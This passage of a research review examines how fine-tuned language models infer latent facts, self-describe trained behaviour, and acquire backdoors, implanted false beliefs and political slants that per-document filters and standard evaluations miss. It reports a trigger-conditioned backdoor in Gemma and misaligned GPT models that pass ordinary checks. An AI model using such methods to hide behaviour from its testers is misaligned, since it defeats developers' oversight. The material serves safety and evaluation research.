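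They compared the vectors by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Forty vectors make 780 pairs, and for nearly all of them the absolute value was close to 1. A rank-64 addition can use up to 64 directions, so nothing in the method forced the vectors onto one line. Even the naval passage, which has nothing to do with Tokyo or arithmetic, produced vectors along the same line as the training example.

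However, cosine similarity ignores length, and the researchers took its absolute value, which also removes the difference between a direction and its opposite. The LoRA addition could therefore still vary in strength or sign from one token to the next. Because a true steering vector is the same for every token, the researchers had to check whether a constant vector would have the same effect.

They extracted a common direction from 20 of the vectors in two ways. One was to take the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. The other was to scale each vector to length 1 and average them. In both cases they set the steering vector's length to the average extent of the LoRA vectors along that direction.

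The researchers then removed the LoRA addition and gave the original model only the extracted vector. For the function 3x + 2, this produced out-of-context reasoning in the early layers, but the results varied more and were generally worse than with LoRA. Replacing the LoRA addition with a constant vector evidently lost some of what the layer had learned.

Finally, the researchers did without LoRA. They started with a random unit vector, froze every weight in the model, and trained only the vector on the fine-tuning data. They added it at the last token before the answer in the risk task, and at the tokens of the code name in the city and function tasks. On all three tasks, the trained vectors did as well as LoRA or better. A vector of a few thousand numbers can therefore hold enough information about a hidden city or function for the model to answer questions it never saw in training.

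But the researchers specified when the vector should apply by adding it only at the code name, whereas a LoRA addition has to learn this. The result shows that one vector can carry the latent fact, but not how an ordinary fine-tuned model recognises the name and adds the right vector, especially when it has learned five cities at once.

For the risk task, the interim report also tested whether a model has separate mechanisms for making risky choices and for knowing that it makes them. The test involved adding the extracted vector at each of Gemma's 48 layers, at various strengths, and measuring its effect on four sets of ten questions. One set asked about the model's own attitudes, and another asked the same things without the word "you". The other two presented choices, either in the training format or in a new one. The vector affected all four sets at roughly the same layers.

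This suggests that the model may describe itself correctly without having examined its own behaviour. The vector may simply make the idea of risk more active, which makes "risky" a more likely answer to any relevant question, even one that isn't about the model.

### Other inferred traits

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk task and added two others. In one, they trained a model to write code with security holes and then asked whether its code was secure. The other was a game called Make Me Say, in which the model steers a conversation to get the other player to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself. They then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say.

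They used LoRA with rank 1 at a single layer. At that rank a common direction is guaranteed, and the interesting result is that such a restricted change was enough. The table shows the share of answers in which the model described its trained behaviour:

| What changed in the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA at every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 LoRA at the best layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
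| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained from scratch | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The tasks used different models, so scores in different columns are not comparable. In the word game, fine-tuning every layer had a small advantage, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity.

They also tried each task's vectors on the other task. With a vector from the insecure-code task, only about 11% of answers to the risk questions counted as self-aware. With a vector from the risk task, about 20% of answers to the code questions did. The table has no results for untrained models, so these scores can serve as a baseline. The low scores also indicate that training had not given the models a general ability to describe themselves.

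### A concept that the model already has

Wang and colleagues offer what they call a fuzzy hypothesis to explain these results. Before fine-tuning, the model already represents the hidden concept, such as Tokyo, caution or multiplying by 3 and adding 2, and later parts of the network use that representation for many purposes. Fine-tuning finds a vector that evokes the concept, so the model can then do with the code name everything it could already do with the concept.

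This would explain why a model can name a city's food after training only on distances. The distance questions trained the model to link the code name to Tokyo, which it already associated with sushi.

It is also possible to see how training might find such a vector. In the simplest case, each step uses one document. If Lᵢ is the model's error on document i and η is the size of a step, then after n steps

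vₙ = v₀ − η(∇L₁ + … + ∇Lₙ),

where each gradient ∇Lᵢ is calculated at the current value of v. A distance from Sydney that fits both Paris and London pushes v towards vectors that evoke either city. A distance from Kinshasa favours Paris. Over thousands of documents, the pushes caused by random errors in the distances largely cancel, while those towards the right city accumulate.

Bayesian inference has a similar form, because taking logarithms turns its product over documents into a sum. The two sums are not equivalent, since the gradients change as v changes and training never calculates a probability for each city. But the comparison shows how evidence could accumulate in one vector even though no single document identifies the city. The concepts that are easiest to evoke might also act as the prior, which is how plausible each candidate is before any evidence. That would fit GPT-3.5's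 tendency to answer Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara.

If fine-tuning depends on existing concepts, its results should depend on the state of the pretrained model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The ability to describe a hidden function or city appeared and disappeared across these checkpoints. The paper also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This training made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

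The paper conjectures that the representations behind these effects can suddenly break or recover during pretraining, which fits well with Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and something else that changes between checkpoints, such as how easily the model learns the training data, could produce the same pattern.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues had already suggested a related mechanism in a forum post about their 2024 paper. A model might learn a new embedding (the vector that represents a token at the network's input) for each code name and store the hidden value there. They thought the full explanation must be more complicated, because the models recognised a name even when a leading space changed how it was split into tokens. A vector added at a later layer avoids this problem if earlier layers already represent both tokenisations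 as the same name.

The models could also choose the right code name when given a value. A vector added at the name's tokens could explain this if the question lists the names as options. But if a model has to produce the name without seeing it, it must get from the value to the name, and a vector added only when the name is present cannot do that.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The hypothesis suggests an obvious candidate for v. Suppose "City 12345" stands for London. Subtracting the activation for the code name from the average activation for London gives

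v = h(London) − h(City 12345),

and adding this to the code name's activation turns it into roughly the activation for London. Wang and colleagues calculated such vectors and found that they worked well in early layers.

Training found very different vectors, however. In the function task, their cosine similarity to the obvious vectors was very low, and a learned vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on the same function that differed only in random seed also produced vectors with low similarity to one another. In the risk task, the trained safety vector had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the one extracted from LoRA.

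So training does not simply recover the model's own vector for a concept. The hypothesis can survive in a weaker form if many different vectors evoke the same concept, which is the explanation that the interim report suggests for the risk task. Suppose, as a simplification, that the next part of the network reads activations only through a matrix M. If n is a vector for which Mn = 0, then

M(h + v + n) = M(h + v),

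and adding n to the steering vector makes no difference. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the part that matters can be a small share of the whole. If two vectors share a useful component of length 1, and each also has an unrelated component of length 3, their cosine similarity is only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Training started from random vectors and included no penalty for leftover parts, so it had little reason to remove them.

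Research on refusal offers some support. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared several ways to make vectors that change whether a model refuses a request. They found that vectors made in different ways worked through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. A vector also kept most of its effect when they set 85–96% of its entries to zero, and some of the entries that mattered were the same across methods.

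That is what one would expect if most of each vector is irrelevant. But models learn to refuse requests before anyone steers them, whereas the vector for a hidden function has to be found from scattered examples. Nobody has shown that the five vectors for one function work through the same circuits. They might produce the right answers in different ways, for example by evoking "multiply by 3" and "add 2" separately in one run and the whole function in another. A useful test would be to isolate what the five vectors have in common and see whether that alone produces the right answers.

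Low similarity is also weak evidence that two vectors stand for different concepts. Bozoukov and colleagues found similarities near zero between their vectors for risk and for insecure code, and concluded that the two kinds of self-awareness have separate representations. But two vectors for the same function can be almost as dissimilar. Removing the insecure-code direction from a risk vector predictably had little effect, because the risk vector contained little of that direction. Their experiment with swapped vectors is better evidence because it measured the vectors' effects.

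### A constant vector with a conditional effect

A single steering vector can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Gemma with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model had to choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. With the same vector added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, the model chose correctly on almost all examples it had not seen in training.

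Attention probably makes this possible. An attention head in a later layer gives each earlier token j a score that depends on q · kⱼ. Here q is a query, which the head computes from the last token's activation with a matrix W_Q, and kⱼ is a key, which it computes from token j. Leaving out some rescaling, adding v to the last token's activation changes the score to

q · kⱼ + (W_Q v) · kⱼ.

The query changes by the same amount in every prompt, but the extra term in the attention score is large only for tokens whose keys match W_Q v. If the trigger's tokens match, the head attends more to them and copies information from them, which may happen to favour risk. When the trigger is missing, no keys match W_Q v, so the extra term stays small.

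The researchers checked this by restoring the queries that the original model would have computed at the last token. The backdoor stopped working when they did this in every layer, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. For refusal, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors worked mostly by changing what attention heads copied. Freezing every attention score reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%.

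But the backdoor experiment failed as a test of out-of-context reasoning. Betley and colleagues had found that models with a backdoor could, to some extent, report having one. Gemma could not, whether trained with LoRA or a steering vector, and it answered questions about having a backdoor less accurately than the original model did. In the interim report, the researchers repeated the experiment with a design closer to Betley's, and the original model, which had no backdoor, reported one as often as the models that did. They concluded that a coding error was not to blame, and that either Gemma was too small or the earlier success had been luck.

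The experiment shows that a steering vector can fit the training data almost perfectly without giving the model a fact it can report. LoRA failed too, so the experiment doesn't show that steering vectors are worse than fine-tuning at producing this kind of self-knowledge. By the account above, the backdoor vector works by redirecting attention to a trigger, which need not evoke any concept of having a backdoor. A vector for Tokyo is more useful because many parts of the network already respond to Tokyo.

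### Sound and unsound associations

The steering-vector account explains how a code name could come to evoke a concept, but not whether the conclusions the model then draws are justified. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim that sound and false conclusions share one mechanism, which they tested by comparing real associations with arbitrary ones.

Researchers fine-tuned five open models on facts about 100 invented people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the same language. The training data included everyone's city but the languages of only four people in each group, and the researchers tested the models on the languages of the other 16. They used the real pairing of cities and languages and four invented pairings. In one invented pairing, each city had the wrong language, so people in Paris might speak Mandarin.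 In another, a person's country of birth determined which programming language they used.

The score is the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. The candidates were the five facts and the five implications, so a model that ranked the five languages first, but in random order, would score 2 on average.

| Pairing | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 7B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
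|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and real language | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| City and wrong language | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Country and programming language | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Profession and disliked colour | 1.64 | 1.84 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.63 |

All the models learned the real pairing almost perfectly. With the invented pairings, 17 of the 20 scores were better than 2, though some only slightly. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best test score, so the results look somewhat better than they would with a rate chosen in advance. The models could often extend an arbitrary pairing to new people after four examples per group, but knowledge from pretraining clearly helped.

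The paper calls the invented cases hallucination because the two facts have no causal link, but that label is debatable. If all four people from Brazil whose programming language is known use Julia, Julia is a reasonable guess for a fifth. The mistake would be to state the guess as a fact, or to rely on a pattern that exists only in the fine-tuning data. The experiment does show that models can extend a pattern without a causal link or any prior reason to expect one.

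To explain this mathematically, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and one attention head. A head has a value matrix W_V, which determines what it reads from a token, and an output matrix W_O, which determines what it writes. With the attention fixed, the score for answer a, given a person s and a relation r such as "speaks", is

M(a, s) + M(a, r), where M = W_O W_Vᵀ.

The researchers compared this model with one that learns M directly as a single matrix. The two can represent exactly the same answers if W_O and W_V are wide enough. Both were trained on 80 people in 20 groups of four, with the implication given for one person in each group. Both fitted the training data, but only the two-matrix version gave the right implications for the other people.

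Many solutions fit the data, and in both versions gradient descent tends towards the smallest M that separates right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. The difference comes from how size is measured. When the model learns M directly, size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When it learns two matrices, size is the nuclear norm, the sum of M's singular values, which are the strengths of the independent patterns that make up M.

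A small example shows why this matters. Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data also mention that Alice speaks French. The number x stands for how strongly the model links Raul with French:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm of this matrix is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x is 0, so a model that minimizes it learns nothing about Raul's language. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest when x is 1. Raul's column is then the same as Alice's, so one pattern describes both people. Giving Raul a separate pattern, with Paris but without French, would make the nuclear norm larger. The calculation does not depend on whether living in Paris is a good reason to expect someone to speak French.

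The paper's main theorem covers the full problem. If each group has m_train people whose implications are in the training data and m_test people whose implications are missing, then, under certain regularity conditions, the right answer for a new person beats every other answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1).

This is 0.5 with four people of the first kind and 16 of the second, as in the experiment on language models. The margin is positive even if only one person in each group has a known implication, which could explain why so few examples were enough. The corresponding margin over the other implications is zero for the version that learns M directly, so the model can only guess.

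The proof applies to a much simpler network than the five language models, and its main result assumes fixed attention. It also covers a different problem from City 50337. Huang's data includes both the fact and the implication for some people, so the model can copy the pattern from those examples. In the city task, no training document connects a code name with a country or a dish, so the connection has to come from pretraining.

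The theory may still help explain why the LoRA vectors in Gemma lay along one line. LoRA's addition is also a product of two matrices, BA, and a preference for few patterns would favour one direction over 64. This connection is only plausible, because Huang and colleagues did not analyse LoRA, and ordinary fine-tuning uses early stopping and adaptive optimisers, which differ from the conditions of their proof.

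### Whether this is reasoning

A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' forum post, whom the researchers call Steven, found the results unsurprising and the use of "reasoning" "a bit dubious". Steven argued that GPT-3.5 must already have had some internal representation of a function such as x − 176, because it could discuss the function when a prompt mentioned it. At first, the unfamiliar function name in the training data would activate that representation only slightly, along with countless others. Each of the thousands of training steps would then strengthen the connection between the name and the right concept. On this view, fine-tuning adds only that connection, and the model already has everything else from pretraining, including the ability to put the concept into words.

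Wang's experiments, published a year later, support much of this. For the function 3x + 2, changing the model only at layer 2 was enough. Steven had also suggested that in the mixture task, which has no code name, any input in the training format might evoke the hidden pair of functions. A steering vector added in every prompt would have the same effect.

One of the researchers replied that this could not be the whole explanation, because the models predicted the training data much more reliably than they stated the hidden value. If learning to predict outputs meant evoking the right concept, a model that predicted well should also have been able to define the function.

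In a quick check across models and functions, the researchers found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range and how well it defined the function. One model, trained on the function 1.75x, predicted accurately within the training range, but its definitions included 2x and 3.5x. Its predictions fit 1.75x much better than they fit these definitions.

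This is hard to explain if a single concept produces both kinds of answer. But the check was informal, and both scores are noisy. A model that knows the function can still make arithmetic mistakes on large inputs, or answer a request for a definition with the text that Python prints for a function object. The code name might also evoke several related concepts, such as "multiply by a number a little under 2", which would give good predictions but poor definitions.

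In the primer *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans uses "reasoning" broadly to include probabilistic and inductive inference, some of which can happen during training as the model finds a way to compress the data. Compression fits the city task well, since "Paris" is a much shorter description than a list of 5,000 distances.

Steven and Evans may disagree less about what the network does than about which process to call inference. When someone asks about City 50337, the finished model probably links the code name to the concept of Paris and answers as it would for any other mention of Paris, without working out the location from distances. "Association" is a fair description of that. But training had to select Paris from all the places the model knows, using evidence that no single document contained. That selection is an inference in the statistical sense, even if it involves no sequence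 of steps like those in a written argument.

The steering-vector account is also more convincing for some tasks than for others. Wang and colleagues did not test coins or parity, where the evidence is a set of equations that have to fit together. It is also less obvious how evoking an existing concept could teach a model the order of new items, since it has no existing concept of them. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, studies this kind of problem by training only the embeddings of new tokens on statements such as a < b and b < c, then testing the model on a < c. This method also stores everything the model learns in vectors for the new names, but those vectors have to capture how the items relate to one another.

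A third participant in the forum discussion, Thane, accepted Steven's explanation and found it alarming. If training can add one implicit concept, it might then build others from it, until the model relies on ideas that appear nowhere in its data and that nobody knows to look for. The steering vector experiments do not test this, since each adds a single concept that people already have a word for. Models have difficulty combining two synthetic facts, which suggests that they would not easily build concepts this way in one pass through the network. This is weaker evidence about training, which has many more steps in which to connect one new concept to the next.

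## Why checks on single outputs miss an inferred fact

A developer who worries that a model might learn something unwanted can check the training data before fine-tuning or question the model afterwards. Both checks usually examine one document or answer at a time. They can miss an inferred fact because no document states it and most answers are unrelated to it.

### Reading the training documents

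In the city and coin tasks, each document carried too little evidence to reveal the hidden value, so a reviewer who judged the documents one at a time would find nothing to remove. Suppose a filter deletes any document that alone doubles the odds of some harmful conclusion, and each document in a dataset multiplies those odds by only 1.01. Every document passes, but 500 of them, if independent, multiply the odds by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

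*From Data to Behavior* (2026) compared ways to predict, before training, how a dataset would change a model. Checks based on keywords and on meaning predicted no risk. But in a task called Panda, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B showed the unintended behaviour at a rate of 63.4% after fine-tuning. A method that used the model itself predicted 23.2%, which was far too low but would still have been a warning.

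Human reviewers can miss the problem too. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) read every answer in the small datasets they generated for fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and searched them for off-topic keywords. Every dataset also passed OpenAI's moderation check, including one with deliberately false advice about food safety. Fine-tuning on these datasets nevertheless changed the views the models expressed on subjects that the data never mentioned.

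Reading documents together works better, provided the reviewer knows how to group them. Someone who collected every line about City 50337 could use the distances to draw circles and find that the city is Paris. But in the task with a hidden pair of functions, the documents have no name to group them by. A reader of 200 economics answers might notice a political slant without suspecting that it would affect what the model writes about criminal justice.

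### Comparing answers to ordinary prompts

Another check is to give the original model and the fine-tuned model the same prompts and look for differences. Let q be the share of prompts for which the hidden fact matters, and let r be the probability that the answer then reveals it. The probability that n random prompts all miss the fact is

(1 − qr)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nqr).

If one prompt in a million would reveal the fact, there is about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) that none of 100,000 random prompts would reveal it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million prompts. Yet a model that later answers a billion similar prompts would reveal the fact about a thousand times.

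Researchers can estimate rare failures from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test query produces a particular behaviour, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could make forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But someone has to specify the behaviour first, and the forecast is only useful if later queries resemble the tested ones.

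Nobody asks a chatbot about a code name like City 50337 by accident, so q is practically zero for ordinary prompts, and no realistic number of them will reveal the fact.

Even a fact that affects ordinary conversations may go unnoticed among other differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two automated methods for describing how a fine-tuned model's outputs differ from the original's. One test model had learned to assume that the user was female, but neither method found this. Both instead reported that the model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. These differences were real side effects of fine-tuning.

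Some behaviour appears only when the prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Further training on helpful, harmless and honest replies steadily reduced their bad behaviour on the standard evaluation. But with a system prompt about coding, the bad behaviour persisted even after training on 10,000 such replies, and other coding-related prompts also triggered it. A developer who ran only the standard evaluation could have approved these models.

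### Facts that matter only in pairs

Testing each fact a model has learned can still miss what follows from two of them together. Suppose a model learns during fine-tuning that City 50337 is Paris and, from separate documents, that a company will open its next office in City 50337. The model can answer a question about either fact without revealing where the office will be. It needs both facts to answer a question such as "In which country will the office open?"

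The number of pairs among N facts is N(N − 1)/2, so 1,000 facts form

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs.

A set of 1,000 facts contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A tester who asks about each fact alone tests none of the pairs, and a random sample of 5,000 pairs covers only 1% of them.

Most pairs of facts have nothing in common, so a tester with a complete list of the facts can skip them. If each fact shares a subject with five others, only 2,500 pairs are left to try. But any list compiled from the training documents will be missing the latent facts. The model can also combine new facts with anything it knew before, as it did with the identity of City 50337 and French cooking.

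The test must also let the model write out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of synthetic facts in separate documents, and the models could combine the facts only by writing out the steps. A test that accepted only one-word answers would have missed this ability.

### How the form of the question changes the verdict

A model may be able to recall a fact but not use it, or the reverse. The chatbot models could recall Pangolin's description without acting on it, while GPT-3.5 could use a hidden pair of functions that it had trouble naming. A tester who tried only one kind of question would have concluded that one model had learned its fact and the other had not.

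A check's result also depends on whether the question names the subject or describes it, because fine-tuned models are often bad at reversing what they have learned. A model that has linked a code name to Paris may still give an ordinary answer to a question about Paris that leaves out the code name.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed tests to measure how deeply a fact is embedded in a model. For each of 24 false facts, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. One of the facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents stated each fact openly, so the model had nothing to infer, but testing for a fact stored in the weights is about as difficult either way.

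| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Open question | Answer a question about the fact itself |
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Indirect consequence | Describe safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |
| Warning | Answer from first principles after a warning that its training included something false |
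| Critique | Find the error in a text that assumes the fact |
| Debate | Defend its answer over four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet |

The researchers gave the same tests to models that had not been fine-tuned but whose prompts described the fact persuasively. Both kinds of model used most of the false facts in practical tasks and estimates. When given a warning or put in a debate, the prompted models often stopped affirming the fact, while the fine-tuned ones usually kept affirming it unless it was wildly implausible. Asking only for the oven code would not have revealed this difference.

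The same model can give conflicting results on different tasks. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, one model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text. Neither result alone shows whether the model believes the law.

The researchers also varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the total number of documents at 40,000. Using more prompts barely affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. Two models could therefore answer a direct question equally well even though only one could apply the fact widely.

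Longer reasoning made little difference in this study. The researchers tried four ways of having Qwen3-32B think critically before answering, for up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently weakened its belief in the false facts.

A high score can also have nothing to do with fine-tuning. The researchers tested surprising real events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was that these events had not happened. The original Llama often agreed with the false version already. A tester who didn't compare the fine-tuned model with the original would have wrongly attributed that belief to fine-tuning.

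Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reused several of these tests on a model trained to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as true. An answer counted only if it relied on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the model's score rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. It did worse on questions that assumed the truth and when a user challenged its answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that did not mention the source, which raised some scores further. They warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

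### Political views after training on economics or music

These tests all start from a known fact, but Graham and colleagues studied what happens when training data imply a broader outlook that nobody intended to teach. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions. The answers were in dry academic prose, and the instructions ruled out any mention of parties, politicians or subjects outside economics. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version.

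They did the same with 100 questions about musical taste. One set of answers favoured country music and the other favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. A third pair of datasets, with about 150 questions, contrasted the belief that classical music is superior with openness to all music.

Graham and colleagues tested the models on about 500 prompts, on topics from criminal justice to technology habits. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The table shows the average change from the original model on political and cultural topics, so negative numbers are shifts to the right.

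| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Country music preferred | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop preferred | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Classical music superior | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Open to all music | +0.16 | +0.08 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the two economics datasets moved its answers in opposite directions on all ten topics. Both datasets contained the same questions, so the difference between the two models must come from the slant of the training answers. A general effect of fine-tuning, such as a greater willingness to give opinions, would have moved both models in the same direction. The pattern also appeared when models from three other families judged the answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, stayed within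 one percentage point of the original model's, so a routine check of the models' abilities would have found nothing wrong.

The results for Gemma are weaker. The model trained on balanced economics moved slightly further right than the one trained on right-leaning answers, so the latter's −0.04 is poor evidence that the slant had any effect. A multiple-choice test did separate these two models in the expected direction.

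Several other results were null or close to it:

- The belief in classical music had almost no average effect on GPT-4.1. It moved answers to the left on the environment and to the right on personal relationships, perhaps because a snobbish music professor has no obvious politics.
- On questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, the right-leaning economics model moved by −0.02 and the left-leaning one by +0.05.
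- Models trained on right-leaning economics chose starboard over port more often than the original did, but their choices between east and west did not change. A simple association with the word "right" could explain this.
- Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant conversations halved the shift from left-leaning economics. It reduced the shift from right-leaning economics to −0.02, with a statistically significant change on only two of the ten topics.

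The shift also occurs without synthetic text. Training on question-and-answer pages from conservative and libertarian think tanks produced a shift of −0.07, and training on pages from progressive ones produced a shift of +0.11. However, these pages were openly political, so they are a weaker test of how far an effect can extend beyond the subject of the training data.

Graham and colleagues also used 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity and the country-music model scored 0.65. The right-leaning and balanced economics models both scored 0.28. In a later run with more samples, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29, and the original 0.14. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from training on academic economics of any kind.

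Answer order can also distort the results when a test uses only one form of question. Each of the 159 multiple-choice questions offered a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer, and the original test always listed the right-leaning one first. The model trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-leaning answer 23% of the time in that order and 62% of the time when the order was reversed. The average is 42%, compared with 70% for the original model, so the model did shift to the right, but by less than the original test suggested.

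The tone of training data can affect a model's behavior even when the content is accurate. One dataset gave correct food safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine. After training on it, the model's score for pushing back against users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Its answers to questions about hobbies also became more credulous, by 0.27 on a separate scale. That scale measured style, so part of the change may be the magazine's tone carrying over.

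Graham and colleagues suggest that the models infer a kind of person from the data and answer as that person would, but they have not identified the mechanism. They also acknowledge that they chose the test topics by hand and could detect only the shifts they had thought to look for.

### A failed prediction about sports fans

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used much simpler data. Each example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with a team's name. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 98 examples with teams from coastal American states, and another on 99 examples with teams from the South. He predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

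Terry registered nine test questions in advance, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties. The models rated their support from 0 to 9 without explanation, and Terry recorded the probabilities of each model's five most likely answers rather than a single answer. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on one number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability much more widely, and sometimes the centre of the distribution moved by several points.

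But the coastal and Southern models changed in similar ways, with no clear shift toward either political side. Both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original model did. The prediction therefore failed, and regional politics cannot explain the changes that the two models share.

Follow-up questions made the changes look less like new beliefs. Both models sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, although the original model almost always gave 9. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain the low rating, some of its answers defended the rating, but others called marriage equality a basic human right or gave 9 as the intended rating. The coastal model's answers were even less coherent. Someone who looked only at the ratings might have reported a hidden change in the models' political beliefs.

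Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, or may have become less coherent. Training another copy on favourite colours would help to test both ideas. The experiment used only one model per dataset and nine questions, so it cannot rule out a political effect with other data or settings. But it is a warning that a change on topics far from the training subject need not come from anything the model inferred.

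### The case for better output testing

A tester who knows the code name can often ask the model directly, since GPT-3.5 named the hidden city in 56% of its answers. Slocum and colleagues also asked without naming the subject. They told their models that recent fine-tuning had given them new information and asked what it was. This was difficult for the models with a single question, but they did better when a second language model, which had not been told the subject either, questioned them for four turns.

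Asking whether a model had any surprising beliefs also worked well, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the question resembled the training data. The models also mentioned the implanted fact about equally often whether the researchers described the new information as true or false, so they were apparently naming whatever was most prominent. After the researchers mixed in web text and marked each synthetic document with a special prefix, the models almost never identified the fact in response to a single question.

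Software can do much of the search. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that compares two models, proposes differences in plain language and checks whether they are real. The researchers tested it on 36 personas that they had given to a model through its prompt. The test questions covered all 36, so the experiment tested whether the system could describe a difference, but not whether it could find a subject that nobody had thought to include.

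Testers can also learn more from each prompt by looking at the probabilities of words the model did not choose. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these probabilities between the original and fine-tuned models. Small differences can point to the subject of fine-tuning even on unrelated text, where the written answers look normal. When a model had learned about two subjects, the method could separate them. This helps when testers don't know the subject in advance, but they need access to the probabilities and must still work out what the words made more likely by fine-tuning mean.

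A precaution that takes less compute is to preview fine-tuning by putting a few training examples in the original model's prompt. Graham and colleagues tested this with five examples at a time. Left-leaning economics examples in the prompt produced an average shift of +0.15 on other topics, compared with about +0.20 from fine-tuning. Right-leaning economics examples produced a shift of only −0.01 in the prompt, compared with −0.20 from fine-tuning. A preview can therefore give useful warning of a shift, but it can't reliably rule one out.

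### Too few prompts or the wrong questions

More prompts help when the current way of choosing them could eventually produce the right one, as in the one-in-a-million case or when pairs are drawn from a complete list of facts. Repeating a standard evaluation that never mentions coding, or a political test that omits the topic that changed, would only measure the same answers more precisely. In Terry's experiment, more samples would have given better estimates of the ratings, but explaining the ratings required follow-up questions and a better control.

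Knowing what to ask can help a tester more than sending many random prompts. A tester who knew only that the hidden places had names like "City 50337" could try every number from 10000 to 99999 in 90,000 questions, while 100,000 random prompts would probably miss a one-in-a-million fact. The tester would still have to separate the model's real knowledge from its guesses. The same search would take about 309 million questions in the functions task, which used random six-letter names. To find the hidden pair of functions, a tester would have to guess the format of the training data instead of a name.

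## Reading an inferred fact from activations

Someone who has a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its answers, and might find a fact that nobody thought to ask about. In the most direct attempt to do this with latent facts, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the steering vectors they had extracted from fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 12B. The logit lens produced readable words for an attitude to risk, but not for a hidden city or function.

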